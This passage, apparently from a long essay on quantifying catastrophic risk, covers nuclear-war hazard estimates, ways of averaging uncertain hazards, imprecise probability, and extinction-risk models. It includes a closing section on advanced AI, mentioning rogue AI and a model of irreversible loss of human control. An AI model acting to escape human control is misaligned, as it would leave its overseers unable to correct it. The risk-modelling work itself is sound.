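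Kennedy and Bundy may have disagreed partly because they were estimating different events. If Kennedy meant any war and Bundy meant a nuclear exchange, both could be right, provided that only one such war in thirty to fifty would have turned nuclear. That is hard to believe given what was discovered later. After learning about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, McNamara said that an American invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire".

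The frequency of such crises is also very uncertain. One crisis in sixty-six years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of anywhere from 0.4 to 84 per thousand years. The table combines this range with the two men's numbers to give the annual hazard from major crises alone.

| Major crises expected in 1,000 years | War in 1 crisis in 100 (Bundy) | War in 1 in 3 (Kennedy, low) | War in 1 in 2 (Kennedy, high) |
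|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0004% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 0.015% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 84 | 0.08% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Only four of the nine values are above 0.1%, and all four depend on Kennedy's odds. With fifteen crises in a thousand years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 14% on Bundy's estimate and 99.8% on Kennedy's lower one. As an estimate of this part of the risk, Hellman's limit of 0.1% is therefore about seven times too high if Bundy was right and at least five times too low if Kennedy was.

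Hellman supports Kennedy's view with evidence that the White House lacked in 1962. According to a crew member, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American destroyers ordered his men to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Because one of the two officers wanted to fire, Hellman gives each an independent 50% chance of deciding to, which makes a 25% chance that both would. If slightly more than a quarter of such launches would have led to full-scale nuclear war, this incident alone would put the chance of such a war during the crisis above one in fifteen.

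The 25% is based on two men in a single incident, which historians study because it came so close to disaster. The officers were also not independent, since one persuaded the other. Hellman mentions accounts in which two of three officers wanted to fire, which would give 30%, and warns that the requirement that all of them agree needs careful examination. The incident is a good reason to go above Bundy's 1%, but whether to go above one in fifteen is still a matter of judgement. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, acknowledge that experts disagree about how close past incidents came to war, and they do not assign numbers to their own model.

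### A poll as support for the bracket

*Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), an earlier statement of the argument written for the National Academies, also cites other people's judgments in support of the 1% estimate. Over ten years, Hellman informally polled about a thousand people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% a year seemed too high and 0.1% too low. He adds that a more formal poll in 2018 found similar results, and that William Perry told him he agreed with the estimate of 1%.

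The poll shows that many people find the bracket reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the hazard. Agreement among a thousand people who know little about nuclear crises does not make their estimate reliable. The question may also have influenced their answers, because people who hear a high value and a low value tend to choose something between them. If Hellman had asked about 1% and 0.01%, many of the same people might have chosen a value near 0.1%.

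Specialists' estimates also conflict with the lower limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median answers implied about a 0.1% annual chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' answers implied even less. This is close to the event Hellman has in mind, since he expects a full-scale war to kill more than a billion people. The forecasters may be wrong, but 0.1% was the middle opinion among those experts, so it is a poor optimistic value. To allow for the views of the superforecasters and Bundy, the bracket would have to extend down to about 0.01%.

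### Combining the brackets

Hellman gives a range only for the starting hazard, which he then holds constant. Estimating a long-run probability also requires a range for the reduction factor. The next table combines his three powers of ten with reduction factors of 0.8 (Garwin's example), 0.99, and 1 (no reduction). The hazard can also rise, so a factor of 1 is not the worst case.

| Starting hazard | Reduction factor | 10 years | 100 years | No limit |
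|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.2% | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 36.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 63.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 100% |

With no limit on the horizon, the results run from 0.5% to 100%, a range too wide to tell us much. A shorter horizon narrows the range, mainly by making the choice of reduction factor matter less. If the hazard starts at 1%, the risk across the three reduction factors ranges from 4.9% to 100% over all time, 4.9% to 63.4% over a century, and 4.4% to 9.6% over a decade. Over a decade, even cutting the hazard by 20% a year only roughly halves the risk.

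Uncertainty about the starting hazard shrinks much less. If the hazard is not reduced, the ten-year probability still ranges from 1.0% to 65.1% across the three starting hazards. People who disagree about the risk over the next decade therefore probably disagree about how dangerous the world is now, and better evidence about the effects of policy would do little to resolve that.

### When the inputs are linked

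Raising either the starting hazard or the reduction factor always raises the result. So if both brackets contain the true values, the true result lies between the all-optimistic and all-pessimistic scenarios, however the inputs are linked. If each bracket has a 90% chance of containing its input, the chance that both do is at least 80%, because the chance that at least one misses is at most 10% + 10% = 20%.

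Both limits are unlikely outcomes, though. Suppose each of two inputs has a one-in-twenty chance of being as bad as its pessimistic value or worse. If the inputs are independent, the chance that both are that bad is one in four hundred, and it falls further as inputs are added. The ends of Lundgren's range for the Cold War require all seven of his main assumptions to err in the same direction. If each were equally likely to err either way, independently of the rest, the chance of that would be one in sixty-four.

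The starting hazard and the reduction factor are probably not independent. On Nye's account, the fright of 1962 made leaders more careful in 1963. If danger generally prompts action, leaders would make large cuts to a high hazard but be complacent about a low one. The realistic combinations in the table would then be 10% with a reduction factor of 0.8, and 0.1% with no reduction. These give risks over a century of 40.2% and 9.5%, a much narrower range than 0.5% to over 99.9%. An analyst who presented only the best and worst cases would omit both realistic ones.

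But the link could also run the other way. Hostility between nuclear powers can raise the hazard and also destroy the treaties that might have lowered it, which is roughly how Gross describes recent years. A high hazard would then stay high, while a low one would fall steadily. In that case the extreme scenarios are the realistic ones, and the range stays as wide as the table shows.

Inputs can also be linked by definition. Hellman acknowledges that some people would count the 1961 Berlin crisis as comparable to the Cuban one. Two crises in sixty-six years would suggest about thirty in a thousand years instead of fifteen. But if Berlin was less dangerous than Cuba, counting it also lowers the average chance of war per crisis. Combining the higher count with Kennedy's odds for Cuba would then overstate the risk.

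The past also limits which combinations of current hazard and rate of decline are plausible. If the hazard is 1% today and has been falling by 20% a year, it would have been 100% about twenty-one years ago, so Garwin's reduction factor can only describe a decline that began recently or has yet to begin. A fall of 1% a year is easier to reconcile with history. A hazard of 1% today would have been about 2.2% in 1949, and the chance of no nuclear war since would be 31%. If the hazard is 10% today after the same slow decline, that chance is less than 1 in 300,000. Anyone who assumes a hazard of 10% today must therefore believe that the danger rose sharply in recent years.

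## Averaging the scenarios or keeping the range

Combining three starting hazards with three reduction factors produced eventual probabilities of catastrophe from 0.5% to 100%. An analyst can report that whole range, or weight the scenarios and average them into a single probability. The result of averaging depends heavily on which quantity the analyst averages.

### Averaging hazards and averaging outcomes

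Suppose someone believes that the annual hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 36.8% if the hazard is 0.1% and 0.004% if it is 1%, and the average of those two chances is 18.4%. Averaging the hazards first would give a chance of only 0.9945^1000, or 0.4%, because it assumes a hazard of 0.55%, which they do not believe is the true value.

The table gives the probability of war for three horizons.

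| Horizon | Hazard of 0.1% | Hazard of 1% | Average of the two outcomes | Outcome at the average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 63.4% | 36.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 81.6% | 99.6% |

Averaging the outcomes is correct, because the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by the credence in that hypothesis. Averaging constant hazards first overstates the risk of catastrophe over any horizon longer than a year, by Jensen's inequality. The chance of surviving n years, (1 − h)^n, falls steeply at first as the hazard h rises and then flattens out, so a straight line joining any two points on the curve lies above it. The average of the two survival chances is the midpoint of that line, while the survival chance at the average hazard is lower, on the curve itself.

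All this assumes that the annual hazard is unknown but constant. If it instead changed at random every year, with an even chance of being 0.1% or 1%, the chance of surviving any given year would be 99.45% regardless of the past, and 0.4% would be the correct chance of surviving 1,000 years. The real hazard probably falls somewhere between these cases, since relations between nuclear powers can stay tense or calm for decades and then change.

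Averaging the yearly cut can lead to the opposite error. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and the yearly cut is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The eventual probability of catastrophe is 63.3% with the 1% cut and 4.9% with the 20% cut, which averages 34.1%. The average cut, 10.5%, would give only 9.1%.

### Weitzman's lowest rate

Economists meet the same problem when they value benefits in the distant future. They shrink each benefit by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, but nobody knows what the right rate will be a century from now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several possible rates, d₁, d₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. If the rates are constant, a dollar in year t is worth e^(−d₁t) today in one scenario and e^(−d₂t) in another. He argues that we should average these discount factors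 and not the rates:

A(t) = p₁e^(−d₁t) + p₂e^(−d₂t) + …

A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $135,000 today at a discount rate of 1% and $45 at 5%. If the two rates are equally likely, its average value is about $67,700, but at the average rate of 3% it would be worth only about $2,500. The 5% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, and the further away the benefit is, the closer the effective discount rate comes to the lowest possible one.

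The algebra is the same with hazards in place of discount rates and chances of survival in place of discount factors. If annual hazards of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the constant hazard that would give the same chance of survival is 0.54% over ten years, 0.45% over a century and 0.17% over 1,000 years, and it approaches 0.1% as the horizon grows. Nearly all of the 18.4% chance of surviving 1,000 years comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.1%.

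Some economists have objected that the highest rate dominates if you compound today's money forward instead of discounting future money back. Freeman (2010) defends Weitzman by showing that a planner who ranks projects by expected future value can reject ones that would make people better off. This dispute doesn't apply to hazard rates, because probability theory allows only one way to average chances of survival.

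The result depends on the low rate lasting. Weitzman notes that if low rates can persist for a very long time but not forever, his conclusion holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia. Similarly, an annual hazard of 0.1% improves the world's odds of surviving 1,000 years only if it stays that low.

### What survival teaches

Years without war are evidence about the true annual hazard. Hellman's three values, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, can start with equal weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance of no war over the observed years at that hazard, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Over the sixty-six years that Hellman counts, those chances are 93.6%, 51.5% and 0.1%.

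| Quiet years | Weight on 0.1% | Weight on 1% | Weight on 10% | Mean hazard | War in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7% | 58% |
| 10 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 2.0% | 45% |
| 66 | 64% | 35% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 29% |
| 300 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0.2% | 13% |

Each year without a catastrophe lowers the mean hazard by the variance of the hazard (a measure of how widely the possible values differ) divided by one minus the mean. If the scenarios start with equal weights, the mean falls from 3.70% to 3.49% after the first such year. It falls more slowly as the high hazards lose weight, and never below 0.1%, the lowest value in the mixture.

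The hazard in this example is constant in all three scenarios, and the mean changes only because the observer's opinion does. Yet a mean hazard that falls from 3.7% to 0.4% in sixty-six years looks like a cut of about 3.2% a year. An analyst who mistook this for a reduction factor and extended it forever would put the eventual probability of war, from that point on, at about 12%, when it is 100% in all three scenarios.

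The observer could have calculated in advance, from the starting weights, how far the average would fall if no catastrophe occurred, whereas a real reduction in the hazard requires something in the world to change. If conditions worsen, the earlier quiet years are a poor guide to the new hazard.

The mean can also keep falling toward zero. With equal starting weights on every hazard from 0 to 100%, which gave 1.3% after 77 quiet years, the mean after n quiet years is 1/(n + 2). It is now 1/79, and another quiet year would lower it to 1/80. Multiplying each year's chance of avoiding war gives a 44% chance of getting through the next century without one, and so a 56% chance of war. Treating the 1.3% as a constant hazard would give 72%. War is still certain eventually, because the sum 1/79 + 1/80 + 1/81 + ... is infinite.

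### A small doubt about the reduction

Averaging also limits how reassuring an estimate of the eventual probability can be. Let q be someone's credence that the hazard never falls. If they are right about that, war is certain eventually, so

eventual probability = q + (1 − q) × (eventual probability if the hazard does fall)

and the total is at least q. With 90% credence in Garwin's schedule and 10% in a constant hazard of 1%, the eventual probability is 14.4%, about three times Garwin's figure. To keep the total down to 5%, one would have to be about 99.9% sure of the schedule. Nothing in the evidence on reduction factors comes close to supporting that much confidence.

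The same reasoning counts against the claim that nuclear war is a mathematical certainty. Giving Garwin's schedule even a 10% chance of being right leaves a 9.5% chance that war never happens.

This kind of doubt may take a very long time to matter. If the 10% credence goes instead to a world where the 20% cuts stop after twenty years, the eventual probability is again 14.4%, but the probability over the next century is only 5.0%.

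### Which midpoint to use

An analyst who has a bracket but no weights may pick a value in the middle. For a bracket from 0.1% to 10%, the arithmetic midpoint is 5.05% and the geometric midpoint is 1%. The table compares these midpoints with three ways of distributing probability over the same bracket.

| Treatment of the bracket from 0.1% to 10% | War in the next year | War within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
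| Arithmetic midpoint, held constant | 5.05% | 99.4% |
| Geometric midpoint, held constant | 1% | 63.4% |
| Half the credence on each end | 5.05% | 54.8% |
| Credence spread evenly over the hazard | 5.05% | 91.0% |
| Credence spread evenly over its logarithm | 2.1% | 60.5% |

Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely should put the chance of war next year at 5.05%, the average of the two. The geometric midpoint, 1%, is a better typical value for someone who is unsure of the order of magnitude. But even that person should put next year's risk above 1%, as the last row shows, because the hazards above 1% raise the average more than those below 1% lower it.

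Geometric averages are more commonly used to merge several people's estimates. On the forum where Rethink Priorities posted its estimate of 1.1% a year, another reader recommended averaging the logarithms of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). The reader said this works better in practice and fits the way Bayes' rule combines evidence. For small probabilities, the method hardly differs from a geometric mean, and it gives 1.04% for the bracket above. For large probabilities, it is more consistent. The geometric mean of a 10% and a 90% chance of war is 30%, but the matching chances of *no* war, 90% and 10%, also have a geometric mean of 30%, so the two results add up to 60% instead of 100%. Averaging the log odds gives 50% for both.

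The arithmetic midpoint also depends almost entirely on the top of the bracket, while the geometric midpoint depends on both ends. Lowering the bottom from 0.1% to 0.01% leaves the arithmetic midpoint almost unchanged but cuts the geometric one from 1% to 0.32%. Doubling the top to 20% roughly doubles the arithmetic midpoint but raises the geometric one only to 1.4%. The years without war limit how high the hazard could be but not how low, so the geometric midpoint is more sensitive than the arithmetic one to the bottom of the bracket, where there is less evidence.

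### The case for keeping the range

Some philosophers think an analyst in this position should represent a belief with a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, rather than settle on one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion but may disagree with one another.

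The main argument for keeping the range is that a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, explains this view well, though he rejects it. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and he asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. On this view, even unlimited computing power would not help, because the evidence is too thin to support an exact figure. One of his more realistic examples is the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. He quotes James Joyce, a philosopher of probability, who holds that imprecise beliefs "are the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Isaac Levi, who says an exact number in such cases can be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

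A single number also fails to show how much evidence lies behind it. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* treats as an early sympathiser, pointed out in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to the weight of evidence behind it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses will put the chance of heads at 50%, and someone who knows nothing about the coin may do the same. Ranges can show the difference, because the first person can still give 50% while the second gives 0 to 100%.

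The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this difference can affect choices. Suppose an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Caution about unknown odds explains both. Some economists reply that people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

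The most serious difficulty with using a single number for a hazard is that there is no natural scale on which to represent ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jacob Chandler with a general version of this argument. If the hazard of war is constant and between 0.1% and 10% a year, the average wait for war is between 10 and 1,000 years. Giving equal credence to equal ranges of the hazard makes the chance that it is below 1% equal to 9%. Giving equal credence to equal ranges of the wait makes that chance 91%, even though a hazard below 1% is the same thing as an average wait of more than 100 years. Somebody who knows only the range has no reason to prefer either calculation, and can avoid choosing by keeping every possible set of weights.

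A weaker objection to single numbers is that they have too many decimal places. One reader of Clifton's post *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* replied that a forecast of 0.50496847 is almost exactly as accurate as one of 0.5, and that it would be hard to find a real decision where the difference mattered. This reply works for forecasts of rain but not for nuclear war, where the ends of the range differ by a factor of a hundred.

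### Endpoints and wide ranges

If the evidence cannot single out 1%, it is hard to see how it can single out 0.1% and 10% as the ends of a range. If the ends are uncertain too, each seems to need its own range, and so on without end. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that it is better to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. For example, predicting the tides requires the moon's gravity, but predicting where a cannonball will land does not. This justifies using a range when its two ends lead to different conclusions. The ends are still arbitrary, though, so an analyst should at least check whether changing them changes the conclusion.

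Another objection is that evidence may be unable to narrow the range. Suppose one member of a two-person committee starts with 90% credence in an annual hazard of 0.1%, 9% in a hazard of 1%, and 1% in a hazard of 10%, and the other has the same weights in reverse. They put the risk of war over the next century at 15% and 96%. After 66 years without war, Bayes' rule lowers these estimates to 12% and 55%, so the top of the range falls much further than the bottom. But if the committee also includes someone who is certain that the hazard is 10%, no number of years without war will change that member's mind, and the top of the range will stay near 100%.

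Philosophers call this belief inertia. The usual reply is to leave out members who are certain of anything the evidence has not established. Peter Walley, a statistician who wrote an influential book on imprecise probability, accepted that someone who starts from total ignorance learns nothing, but argued that starting points close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. However, the evidence does not determine which extreme opinions to leave out. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma for those who want beliefs to reflect only the evidence, since ways of escaping inertia seem to rely on something besides evidence.

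Using a single number would not solve the whole problem. The record since 1949 is almost equally likely whether the hazard was always 0.5% or began at 1% and fell by 2% a year. Someone who started with 50% credence in each would now have 50.3% in the constant hazard. The evidence barely changes that credence, just as it barely narrows a range, but the precise figure makes this harder to notice.

Evidence can even widen a range. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone knows whether a claim is true, but you have no idea. They write the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then toss it. Before you look, your probability of heads is 50%. If the claim lands face up, the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your probability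 of heads now ranges from 0 to 100%. White thinks something has gone wrong, because you seem to have learned nothing relevant. Defenders answer that anyone who gave the claim a definite probability other than 50% would have learned something from the toss, and that the wide range reflects all those probabilities at once.

### Two bets on rain

Elga's own objection is that ranges give poor guidance for action. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. They care only about money and know they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B reverses these payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But taken alone, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Many rules for acting on a range allow the person to decline each bet in turn and so give up a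 guaranteed $5, which nobody with a single probability would do.

One solution is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, so that a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too vague to fix a probability should also be too vague to fix a price. He also rejects rules that require the second choice to fit the first. Someone who has just declined Bet A faces the same consequences from Bet B as someone who never heard of Bet A, so if both care only about money, the same choices should be rational for them.

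Critics then found a rule for ranges that forbids declining both bets, as Elga acknowledged in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. His example shows that a person who judges each choice separately with a wide range of probabilities can miss a certain gain, but not that the evidence about rain supports any particular number.

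Keeping the range may be a bigger problem for decisions about the distant future. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that the case for definite beliefs is unconvincing, but also that if our estimates of long-term effects ought to be severely indeterminate, we may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or neutral on balance.

### The case for a single number

Bayesians can answer the complaint that a single number hides how much evidence supports it. One person might be sure that the annual hazard is 3.7%, while another gives equal weights to 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Both put the chance of war next year at 3.7%. After sixty-six quiet years, the first person still says 3.7%, but the second says 0.4%. The weights show how much new evidence would change each person's estimate. This is a good answer, but it works only if the analyst publishes the weights along with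 the average. Carr (2019) similarly argues that we can represent thin evidence by precise probabilities together with uncertainty about what one ought to believe.

Single numbers are also easier to check. A scoring rule grades forecasts for accuracy, and it is "strictly proper" if forecasters can expect the best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. This would be a strong reason to ask for single numbers in a forecasting tournament, but it matters less for nuclear war, where there are almost no results to score.

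Lyon (2017) combines the two approaches by adding a best guess to the range, and reports evidence that this can make combined estimates more accurate. For a hazard, an analyst could use the best guess to calculate expected losses, and the range would show readers how far other defensible estimates are from that guess.

Even if Elga is right, people don't all have to choose the same number, because he says that several precise opinions may be rational on the same evidence. The two committee members who started with opposite weights both have precise opinions and have updated correctly on sixty-six years without war. One puts the risk over the next century at 12% and the other at 55%, so a government that consults them both still has a range.

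## The same calculation for human extinction and advanced AI

Estimating the long-run risk of human extinction requires the same two inputs as the nuclear calculation: the current hazard and how it will change. Estimates of the current hazard are often alarming, and the philosopher David Thorstad collects several in *High risk, low reward*. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100. A hazard of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. If it stayed constant, humanity would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of surviving another thousand years.

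Many people who give high figures think humanity is going through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", when it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage that power. They expect the risk to drop to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives this period. Their hypothesis assumes one large cut in the hazard at the end of the dangerous period instead of Garwin's small cut every year.

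### What it is worth to make one century safer

Thorstad argues that the large value people claim for reducing extinction risk depends on this hypothesis. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same hazard h, measured here per century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + … = v(1 − h)/h

At a hazard of 20% the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

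Suppose we can cut this century's hazard, h, by a fraction f but cannot affect the hazard in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fh. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of the future after it, together worth v/h. The gain is fh × v/h, or fv. The hazard cancels out because a higher hazard means more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century.

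Changing the other assumptions raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting a 20% hazard by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century. Without that growth, cutting the hazard by a tenth in *every* century is worth slightly more, about 0.56 centuries. The value is much larger if the hazard later drops. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk if the hazard is 20% a century during the perilous period.

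| Hazard per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The perilous period must be short, because humanity is unlikely to survive a long one whatever we do now. The hazard afterward must also be extremely low. The bottom row requires about one in a million a year, more than 2,000 times lower than 0.22%. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall, because pessimists attribute the high risk to powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still.

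Sagan and Ord reply that humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tests one version, in which nations unite and act for everyone. Several countries hold at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting could give each of them at most twenty times as many people to protect. He concludes that it could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to them, far short of the reduction in risk that the pessimist needs. But a motive twenty times as strong might cut the risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

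Another reply is that advanced AI could end the perilous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this argument for later. Muñoz Morán, in *Technical Report*, extends the simple model to more complicated paths of risk and to risk reductions of different durations, so readers can test how much the value of reducing risk depends on each assumption.

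A stronger reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives 1% credence to the most favourable case in the table and 99% to a constant hazard of 20%. The 10% cut is then worth 1.7 centuries on average, seventeen times its value in the simple model. To defeat the case for reducing extinction risk, a critic would therefore have to show that the hypothesis is very improbable, not just poorly supported. But the reply also makes the answer proportional to a small credence that no evidence can determine precisely. If that credence is 0.01% instead of 1%, the favourable case adds almost nothing.

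### Growing richer as a reason for the hazard to fall

The most developed argument for a falling hazard comes from economics. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, models a society that divides its workers and researchers between ordinary consumption and safety. As Thorstad sets it out, the hazard at any time is

constant × (consumption)^ε ÷ (safety output)^β

where ε and β measure how strongly each kind of output affects the risk. This gives the reduction factor a cause. If both exponents are 1, for example, and consumption grows by 1% a year while safety output grows by 3%, the hazard falls by about 2% a year.

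Safety output might grow faster because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. A planner who weighs consumption against survival will therefore move more and more resources into safety. The hazard first rises with consumption and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. With suitable exponents and the best possible allocation, the hazard falls exponentially towards zero, so its sum over time is finite and humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. In Thorstad's simple model, a chance of surviving forever would make the expected value of the future infinite.

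Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster growth can lower the total risk even without a shift towards safety, because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose society must spend twenty years at a dangerous level, with a hazard of 1% a year, before it reaches a safe one. The probability of catastrophe is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts ten years and the probability falls to 10%. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

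How much this supports the time of perils hypothesis depends on whether safety work is as effective as the model assumes. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, such as engineered pandemics and rogue AI, come more from technology than from consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. He also doubts that governments would allocate resources in the best way, because each would prefer that others pay for global safety.

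Rivalry could keep the hazard high even in a rich world. A commenter in another thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how much people consume. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk from AI depends partly on market structure and institutions, which affect how firms divide resources between speed and safety.

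*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the opposite case, in which AI drives growth and nobody mitigates the risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a constant amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In another, it rises towards a fixed limit. Extinction is eventually certain in both versions if growth continues. The growth models therefore leave open whether the hazard will fall, which depends on how fast safety improves relative to danger.

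Some evidence suggests that rich countries do shift towards safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) notes that health has taken a rising share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these trends mostly concern ordinary dangers to people now alive, and greater effort does not show that the chance of extinction has fallen.

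### Rival forecasts in a decision about science

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses both inputs to ask whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He models this danger as a jump in yearly risk at some point in the near future, and the jump comes sooner if science speeds up. He too calls the period after the jump a time of perils, though he means only biological dangers.

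His forecasts come from the same 2022 tournament as some of the nuclear ones. About 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half specialists, and they debated one another's answers before giving final ones. One question asked for the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median answers were 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The specialists' were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. Converting these totals into yearly hazards gives the following rough figures.

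| Implied yearly chance of such a pandemic | Until 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Specialists | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

The specialists' answers imply a hazard that more than doubles after 2030 and then falls to about a seventh of that level. The groups disagree about the next few decades but hardly at all about the second half of the century. Medians for different dates can come from different people, so using medians may account for part of the fall.

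Clancy finds that the specialists' and the superforecasters' forecasts both favor faster science if any risk to civilization itself is ignored. In that case, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people a year on average. He estimates that the specialists expect about twenty times as many deaths as the superforecasters, but both forecasts are well below that limit.

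The disagreement matters once he includes extinction, where the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is a mistake under the specialists' estimate if the future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare. That threshold would be vastly higher under the superforecasters' estimate, and simple proportion suggests at least 14,000 years.

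Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but choosing between the groups does not settle whether faster science is worthwhile, because the value of the future also depends on the hazard. In Thorstad's simple model, a constant hazard of 20% a century makes the future worth 400 years. Faster science would then be a mistake on the specialists' numbers but worthwhile on the superforecasters'. If the total hazard were only 0.1% a century, the future would be worth about 100,000 years, and faster science would be a mistake on either group's numbers. The lower forecasts are therefore less reassuring to someone who expects risks to stay low, because that person has more future to lose.

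### Hazard per month and hazard per step

All these calculations assume that danger accumulates over time. Some dangers instead come from doing something new, such as running a risky experiment for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind state risk and the second transition risk. In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, they note that running a set of dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change the cumulative transition risk. Faster growth raises that risk only if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

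The distinction is central to several 2026 papers on AI by the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between two milestones. It begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. In words, his formula for the hazard is

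hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

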